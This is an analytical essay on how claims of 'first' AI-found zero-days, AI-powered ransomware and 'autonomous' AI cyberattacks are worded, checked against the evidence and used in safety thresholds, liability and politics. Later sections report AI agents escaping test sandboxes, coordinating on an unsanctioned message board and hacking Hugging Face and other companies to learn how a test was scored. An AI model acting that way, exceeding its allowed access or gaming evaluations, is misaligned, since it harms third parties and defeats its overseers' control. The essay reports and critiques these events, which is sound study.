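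Vulnhuntr looks for files that handle outside input and prompts Anthropic's model Claude to suggest possible flaws. Claude then requests more code until it has traced the input from where it enters the program to where it has an effect. For each suspected flaw, the tool drafts an exploit and gives a confidence score from 1 to 10. McInerney said that the maintainers had not known about any of the flaws, which makes them zero-days in the vendor-based sense. He used "in the wild" to mean public software projects, not attacks.

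The words "world's first" and "autonomous" have less support. Ortega had published his OpenBSD flaw four months earlier, and Team Atlanta's system had already found and patched a bug without human help. McInerney said he usually picked the one or two files that handled outside input and told Vulnhuntr to analyse only those. The tool could choose files itself, but it then often scanned 10 to 20. Choosing the right file is a useful part of the search, so he deserves part of the credit for flaws found that way.

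McInerney dismissed earlier academic claims as "misleading". He cited a paper from the Illinois group, whose researchers had given their AI targets they knew to be vulnerable. Daniel Kang, a member of the group, replied that security researchers routinely test tools on simulated environments and past vulnerabilities. But he added, "The correct thing to say is that we simulate the zero-day setting."

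Kang objected in turn that Vulnhuntr did not carry out exploits and that Protect AI had published neither an analysis of false positives nor a comparison with existing tools. McInerney answered that the flaws were easy to exploit once found and that the draft exploits usually needed only minor changes. The Illinois agents exploited flaws that other people had already found, while Vulnhuntr found new flaws and drafted exploits that people had to finish.

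### PromptLock, ransomware from a university

In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. PromptLock sent prewritten prompts to a language model that anyone can download, and ran the scripts the model returned. The scripts could search, copy and encrypt the victim's files. A function for destroying files appeared unfinished.

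ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus products to scan. A file can appear there without having been used in an attack. ESET said it had not seen the program in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or a work in progress.

The qualifiers soon disappeared, first from ESET's own publicity. The headline of its press release called PromptLock "the first AI-powered ransomware", without "known". The next day, *PromptLock* (2025), by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, used "First-Ever" in its headline, although the article described the program as probably a proof of concept. Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, kept "known" but added "in the wild", which contradicted ESET's account.

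PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built it to show that language models could carry out complete attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the team uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing and that ESET found it there without knowing its origin.

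On 3 September, ESET updated its post to say that the researchers had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It maintained that its "findings remain valid" and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET's claim depends on whether a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware. PromptLock could encrypt files, so it counts if "ransomware" describes what a program can do. NYU Tandon says it was "not actual malware", which makes sense if a program is malware only when somebody intends to use it for harm. The word "known" is also awkward, because the students who wrote the program knew about it before ESET did. ESET's literal claim is defensible, but most readers probably took it to mean that criminals had begun using such a program, and ESET had no evidence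 of that.

A cybercriminal had already used Claude to develop, refine and distribute several ransomware variants, according to the same Infosecurity Magazine article. ESET's wording excludes this case because "AI-powered" refers to a program that calls a model while it runs, and this criminal used a model beforehand to write the program. The technical difference is real, but in August 2025 a company had more reason to worry about extortion from the criminal's ransomware than from the students'.

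### The exploit that Google attributed to AI

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI". The claim covers only cases the group itself had identified.

The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, but two-factor authentication exists to stop people who have stolen a password. The flaw came from a programmer's mistaken assumption in the code about what to trust.

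Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the script, which had long explanations like those in tutorials, detailed help menus and very tidy formatting. The script also gave the flaw a severity score that did not exist. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, reviewed the findings before Google published them. In traeai's *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw*, a repost from the New York Times, he said it can be hard to tell who wrote a piece of code but called this evidence "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene". John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said Google had other indicators, but he declined to discuss them.

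Based on the published evidence, a model likely wrote much or all of the script. The script includes a tutorial and an invented severity score, and a criminal would have little reason to write either for a secret exploit, especially the score.

The evidence that AI also found the flaw is much weaker. In its report, Google expresses "high confidence" that a model supported both the discovery of the flaw and its "weaponization", meaning turning it into a usable exploit. (The New York Times quoted this sentence with the word "likely", which Google's page does not have.) But CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reported that the group had yet to determine whether AI discovered the flaw. A script's style can't show whether AI found the flaw, because a person could find it and then ask a model to write the exploit.

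Google also argued that language models are good at finding this kind of flaw, in which the code runs correctly but contradicts what its programmer intended. Fuzzers and other conventional tools tend to miss such flaws. It is therefore plausible that an AI found this one, but competent human reviewers find such flaws too.

Even so, some headlines said hackers had used AI to find the flaw. Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*, wrote that they had used it "to Identify Security Flaw", and the New York Times headline used "Find". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) focuses on building the exploit, which is the better-supported part of the claim. However, the article also reports that the criminals' errors probably interfered with successful use, which leaves some doubt about "working". Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google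 warns* (2026) called it an "AI-assisted exploit", which fits the evidence well.

It is also unclear whether the criminals used the exploit. Google wrote that they had planned a mass attack and that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use". If they never used it, the first AI-developed zero-day that Google identified would not belong in Google's annual count of zero-days, which includes only those exploited in the wild. It would still be a zero-day in the vendor-based sense if the vendor did not know of the flaw before Google reported it.

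Researchers had already used AI to write exploits for unreported flaws, for example with Heelan's agents in QuickJS and Claude Mythos Preview in FreeBSD. Google's claim does not cover these because no criminal or spy was involved. The GTG-1002 campaign is a stronger candidate for an earlier case. In one of Anthropic's examples from 2025, Claude found a flaw in a target's systems, wrote an exploit and broke in. Anthropic did not describe this as a zero-day exploit, but if the software's maker did not know about the flaw, attackers had used an AI-developed zero-day exploit about eight months before Google's report.

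Google does not believe this was the first case. In a statement that Axios quoted, Hultquist said "there are probably many more out there". Criminals can delete the explanations and the false score from a script, so this detection method mostly catches careless ones. The date of the first identified case therefore reflects when Google found good evidence more than when criminals started.

*The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, calls the headlines about Google's finding "technically correct" but considers such an exploit inevitable. It argues that the greater concern is how much judgement attackers now delegate to machines, since they do not have to worry about damaging somebody else's network. The post also warns that signs of AI authorship are becoming less reliable. Google's report describes malware linked to Russia that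 hides its harmful part among model-written code full of chatty comments and repetitive filler.

The post states as fact that the model did the "discovery work", but CyberScoop's report suggests that Google had not established this.

### The "multiple firsts" of GTG-1002

Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign claims "multiple firsts". The same qualifiers separate them:

| Claimed first | Limit on the evidence | What the AI did | Other limits |
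|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign | "Reported" | Orchestrated it | Espionage only |
| A cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention | "Documented", and Anthropic's belief | Carried out most of it | At scale |
| An AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets | "Documented" | Gained access | For intelligence collection |

All three claims to be first concern real targets, unlike those made for Big Sleep and PromptLock. They are also hard to check because Anthropic holds most of the evidence.

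The claim about human intervention is the hardest to disprove. Anthropic gives no thresholds for "largely" or "at scale", so it could reject a rival example by saying that people did too much of the work or that the attack was too small. The claim about high-value targets is more definite, since an intrusion either succeeded or failed. It covers only intelligence collection, so it excludes the extortion case earlier in 2025, in which attackers also used Claude but wanted money.

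None of these firsts is a new hacking technique. Anthropic's report says that the development of the attackers' framework focused on integration rather than new capabilities, which rules out the common misreading that the group or Claude had invented a new way to break into computers. The claimed firsts concern how much of a real operation AI carried out, and attackers can be the first to connect a model to old tools and use them against governments.

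The New York Times later kept most of the qualifications, describing the campaign as the first *reported* cyberattack in which AI gathered sensitive information with *limited* human help. Live Science's headline mentioned a claim of a "world-first AI-powered cyber attack". Without the words "reported", "espionage" and "orchestrated", the claim is wrong by Anthropic's own account, because the extortion case came earlier.

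A year later, Google's report on exploit_agent led to another claim of a first. TechRadar gave Udinmwen's article, *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes* (2026), an alternative headline about the "first fully autonomous cyberattack". Anthropic had claimed the first attack carried out "largely" without people, so both claims can be true only because of the word "fully". But Google's evidence covered the path from a patch to a break-in, and people had probably chosen the targets. Riley's and Arghire's headlines described what the system did with patches and flaws and did not call it a first.

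### Headlines compared with the evidence

| Case | As headlined or advertised | As the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnhuntr, October 2024 | "World's first autonomous AI-discovered 0day vulnerabilities" | An early tool with which a language model found more than a dozen unreported flaws in Python projects, with people sometimes choosing the files |
| Big Sleep, November 2024 | "First Vulnerability Found Using AI" | Possibly the first public case of an AI agent finding an unreported, probably exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software; the faulty code was not yet in an official release |
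| PromptLock, August 2025 | "First-Ever Ransomware Leveraging AI" | The first publicly reported program that used a language model to carry out the steps of a ransomware attack; a university prototype that ESET never saw in an attack |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | "World-first AI-powered cyber attack" | The first publicly reported espionage campaign in which, by Anthropic's account, AI did most of the hands-on work and people approved the main steps |
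| Google's zero-day report, May 2026 | "Hackers Used AI to Identify Security Flaw" | The first case Google identified of criminals with a zero-day exploit that a model probably helped to write; it is unclear whether AI found the flaw or whether the criminals attacked anyone with it |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | "First fully autonomous cyberattack" | The first case Google identified of attackers using AI to get from a vendor's patch to a break-in without human approval |

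## How the words affect risk thresholds, blame and public debate

AI companies use the disputed words in their rules for when a model needs extra safeguards. The words also affect who gets blamed when an AI system attacks a company that nobody told it to attack, and how politicians react to reports they can't check.

### The cyber thresholds at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model's dangerous capabilities reach a certain level, called a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical.

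A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so, for example, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems set up to resist attack) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model.

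A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- **Exploits.** With the right tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must do this in many hardened and critical real-world systems, "without human intervention".
- **Attacks.** It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

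If a model reaches Critical, the framework tells OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

The Critical threshold therefore depends on all three disputed ideas, and the framework's main text defines none of them. Its explanation of the risk also mentions "novel zero-days", which implies that some zero-days are not novel. OpenAI may have meant zero-days that belong to a new class of flaw, or may have added "novel" for emphasis.

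The missing definitions matter less than they would in a criminal law, because OpenAI doesn't apply the threshold mechanically. An internal committee weighs the test results and other evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. But vague terms leave the committee more room for judgement and make it harder for outsiders to check the decision.

OpenAI has also paraphrased both thresholds in ways that change them. It reworded High in a post about cyber resilience and Critical in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

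| Threshold | Framework | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| High, on exploits | "Operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "Zero-day remote exploits" |
| High, on attacks | Automates whole operations | "Meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions |
| Critical, on flaws | "Zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | "Previously unknown security flaws" and ways to exploit them |
| Critical, on people | "Without human intervention" | "Without a person guiding each step" |

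The paraphrase of High is stricter than the framework about flaws and looser about autonomy. A model that turned patches into exploits, as Google's researchers saw exploit_agent do, could reach High under the framework because n-days are very useful to attackers. Under the paraphrase, it could qualify only by helping with intrusions.

The change to the Critical threshold matters more, because a person can approve every major stage of an attack without guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* used the framework's original wording to explain why the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model. OpenAI used the looser wording when it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, on 1 September.

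The evidence for the rating was substantial. According to SecurityWeek, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox to run commands on the underlying machine, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during "expert-led testing". The model may well have met the original wording if the experts only chose the software and judged the results, but it met only the paraphrase if they helped it past obstacles.

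The framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, avoids the disputed words. Its single cyber threshold applies to a model that gives attackers enough "uplift" in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift means the help attackers get beyond what they would have in a world without generative AI. The same threshold applies whether the model works alone or advises a person, and whether the flaws are zero-days or n-days.

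This wording requires Google to estimate how much harm attackers would do with and without the model, which is harder to test than whether an exploit works. Google acknowledges in the framework that such assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A separate document, which Anthropic published to comply with a California law on catastrophic risks, covers cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers of capability.

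Anthropic's policy shows that a company can define "novel". Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons requires a model to be able to replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a small number (for example, "hundreds") of leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI could make its cyber threshold similarly definite by requiring, for example, working exploits for flaws unknown to the vendor in a stated number of listed programs, with no human help after the model receives its target.

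### Three results against one threshold

OpenAI applies its thresholds only to its own models, but other results can be used to test the wording. The table compares three such results with the first route to Critical, which concerns exploits.

| Part of the threshold | Illinois team of agents | GTG-1002 campaign | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zero-day", loosely: the model had no description of the flaw | Yes | Apparently, in the break-in that Anthropic described | Yes |
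| "Zero-day", strictly: the vendor did not know of the flaw | No | Unknown | Yes, apart from the Firefox flaws |
| "Without human intervention", loosely: nobody guided each step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Without human intervention", strictly: no help or approval once the model had its target | Yes, though researchers supplied documents and logins in advance | No | Apparently, until people checked the reports |
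| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | No, mostly obscure web programs in a sandbox | Doubtful, with a handful of successful intrusions | Partly, with flaws in every major operating system and browser but working exploits in fewer |

Under the loose meanings, all three results satisfy "zero-day" and "without human intervention", including one from a 2024 system that ran on GPT-4. Only the requirement for many hardened systems keeps the Illinois agents below the threshold. A reader who knew only the Illinois paper's title could easily have thought GPT-4 was close to Critical.

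Under the strict meanings, the Illinois result does not meet the threshold's "zero-day" requirement, and GTG-1002 does not meet its requirement of no human intervention. Mythos Preview meets both, so its rating would depend on how many systems count as "many" and on what counts as "functional". The threshold requires functional exploits, whereas Anthropic's headline figure of thousands counted vulnerabilities.

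GTG-1002 comes a little closer to Critical by the second route, which requires a "novel" strategy. The campaign was novel if the word means the first publicly reported of its kind, but not if it means a new technique, since the attackers used ordinary tools. Either way, the campaign doesn't qualify, because this route also requires that the model receive only a high-level goal, and the operators kept approving the model's next moves.

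A definition can also be too strict for this purpose. Google counts a zero-day only if somebody has exploited it in the wild. That rule suits an annual count of attacks, but in a safety threshold it would mean that no laboratory test could show a model to be dangerous. The model's developer would find out only after attackers had used it on real victims. Counting the choice of target as human intervention would cause the same problem, because a person chooses the target in every planned test.

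For a safety rule, a definition that is too loose is usually better than one that is too strict. If OpenAI rates a fairly harmless model as Critical, it loses time and money, but underrating a dangerous one could lead to serious attacks. Overrating still hurts defenders, though. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a group of testers, which kept many security teams, as well as criminals, from using them.

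### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026), OpenAI called this the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed three attacks by its models during tests, and Meta disclosed one. The UK's AI Security Institute reported two more, one by an Anthropic model and one by an OpenAI model. In September, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) reported attacks by Google's models.

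"Autonomous" had a new meaning in these reports. People chose the targets that XBOW's agent and the GTG-1002 framework attacked, but nobody chose the victim in the Hugging Face case. ABC News described such incidents as attacks by AI "on its own initiative". OpenAI's claim to a first and Anthropic's claim about GTG-1002 can both be true only because the companies were describing different kinds of independence.

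METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

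OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the agents "were not instructed to target Hugging Face". It also says that they were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full hacking ability. The division of work was roughly as follows:

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the task | OpenAI |
| Reducing the safeguards | OpenAI |
| Building the barriers around the test | OpenAI |
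| Choosing Hugging Face as a target | The agents |
| Planning and carrying out the attack | The agents |
| Approving the attack | Nobody |

"Autonomous" accurately describes the last three rows but doesn't cover the first three. Some analysts made this point to ABC News, noting that people had deliberately removed safeguards and that the models were pursuing goals their operators had set. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, found the incidents concerning, but not in a "science fiction-y way". In his view, the companies had given the models a task and an insecure sandbox, and the models had found the hole in it.

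### Does the word excuse the company?

Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, thinks the owners of an AI system that hacks somebody should face criminal charges. "The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane," he told Fortune (quoted in Lake, 2026). He argues that the owners receive the profits, so they should also answer for the damage. He thinks companies could easily avoid many of these incidents by running their tests on machines with no internet connection.

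One could reply to Steinberg that "autonomous" correctly indicates that nobody ordered the agents to act as they did. Investigators need that fact, because an agent that exceeds its instructions calls for different precautions from one that a criminal has aimed at a victim. Steinberg is rejecting the stronger claim that agents are beings with responsibilities of their own, which OpenAI's statement about its instructions doesn't make.

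Both sides can be right. Suppose the security firm that tests Bramley leaves its agent connected to the internet, and overnight the agent breaks into the libraries' payroll company. The attack was autonomous in the sense that nobody told the agent to do it. But the firm chose the agent, the task and the connection, so the payroll company would reasonably ask the firm to pay for the damage.

The absence of an order matters more for the criminal charges Steinberg wants. Hacking offences usually require intent to break in, so a company that never chose the victim has a real defence. Its defence is much weaker against a negligence claim, which usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable.

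California has taken this second approach. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's own framework gives this claim some support. In it, the company warned in April 2025, 15 months before disclosing the attack, that models with strong hacking skills might bypass sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI can answer that it had built barriers for this reason, and that foreseeing a general risk is different from foreseeing that hundreds of agents would work together against one company. That answer is weaker because its test was designed to bring out the models' full hacking ability.

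The headline of Geller's article has Google's models as its subject, while the line below it attributes the incidents to defects in the testing environment, like those that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The second description is more useful for deciding who is responsible, because a company can find and fix a defect in its test.

In *Stop saying AI hacked the system*, Caruana (2026) objects to the usual wording for a different reason. He holds the owners of the hacked systems responsible for the weaknesses that the AI exploited, though he also compares releasing poorly controlled AI to releasing a virus. He likens what the AI did to climbing through an unlocked side window rather than breaking down the front door.

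The comparison fits a system whose owner has ignored an available patch. It doesn't fit the incidents Caruana discusses, because he says the AI found a "previously undiscovered vulnerability" in each one. Owners can't lock a window that nobody knows exists. Even when they could have locked it, their carelessness doesn't excuse whoever sent the intruder.

One of his examples also complicates Steinberg's proposal. An AI agent hacked a gym's booking system to move someone up the queue for a morning class. The agent's "owner" could be the customer who wanted the place or the company that made the agent. Deciding whether to call the agent autonomous doesn't settle which of them should pay.

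"Uninstructed" would be a better word for these attacks, because it means that nobody ordered them but leaves open whether someone set up the conditions for them.

### How Murphy and LeCun read the espionage report

The GTG-1002 report reached politicians within days. Chris Murphy, a Democratic US senator, treated it as a sign of imminent danger and called for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that lobbied for them. LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported.

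Neither reaction depended much on the report's description of the AI's role. Anthropic's phrase "without substantial human intervention" gives much more reason for alarm than its account of the operators' approvals. But a campaign in which one operator can supervise many intrusions is a reasonable subject for legislation, even if that operator approves every break-in.

A weakness in LeCun's theory about the motive is that the attackers used Claude, which only Anthropic can run or license, so the report was mainly evidence that a closed model could be misused. Supporters of restrictions could still argue that Anthropic caught the group by monitoring its own service, and that nobody can monitor a model that attackers run on their own computers. LeCun therefore had a reason to worry about how others would use the report. He also had a personal interest, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy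 on models that anyone could download.

Security specialists had better grounds for distrust, since Anthropic had published no technical indicators. The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier, about a group it believed was linked to China. Volexity claimed less than Anthropic did, and it published technical indicators that readers could check. It explained that no single piece of evidence could prove the attackers had used a language model, and based its conclusion on several signs together, including "nonsensical decisions".

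In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, claimed in a post that the company's Opus model could identify complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan pointed out that Opus appeared to have invented both the bug and the patch in Clinton's example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. That is a poor excuse, because such an audience is the least able to notice the mistake.

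### The costs of overstatement and dismissal

Rohlf, who criticised the Illinois papers, judged in 2024 that language models were not dangerous for security. His judgement was reasonable given the limited evidence he had, but Mythos Preview and exploit_agent have since shown that relying on it to predict the next few years would have been a bad mistake.

Rohlf's objections to the Illinois experiments are still good, and later success by other models doesn't fix the flaws in those experiments. But showing that a claim is exaggerated is not evidence that it will stay false, particularly when the systems are improving quickly.

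Overstated claims can be corrected, sometimes within days. In October 2026, Anthropic told the news site Axios that a Claude model had got around a paywall to reach election data in Georgia. By the following Monday, according to Lake, state officials said Anthropic had confirmed that the model had used a public website and had not bypassed anything. The model had not hacked anyone, though it had still fetched the data without being asked.

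Time lost by dismissing a claim is harder to recover. The last library to patch Bramley took seven months, which was risky in 2024 and would be reckless against a system that writes exploits from patches. Real defenders now have very little time to patch. On 21 October 2026, CISA had seen no attacks on the newly disclosed flaws in PHP. Five days later, it listed them as under attack and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.

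Dismissing such claims therefore looks like the more harmful mistake in this case, though overstating them can lead to dismissal. A specialist who had seen Opus report a bug that didn't exist in 2024 had some reason to doubt Anthropic's next announcement, and the exaggeration probably made later warnings less effective. Overstatement can also waste money if organisations buy protection against futuristic attacks while ordinary ones still work.

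Daniel Card, who had called the GTG-1002 announcement a marketing stunt, complained that most organisations still have bad passwords, missing patches and unsafe backups, and that attackers ruin these organisations with simple scripts. Caruana, who believes AI has changed the economics of hacking, recommends multi-factor authentication, encryption and up-to-date software. Their views of AI are almost opposite, but much of their practical advice is the same, so an organisation can follow it without deciding who is right. Patching will not stop an attack on a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, but encryption and well-protected backups limit the damage once an attacker is inside.
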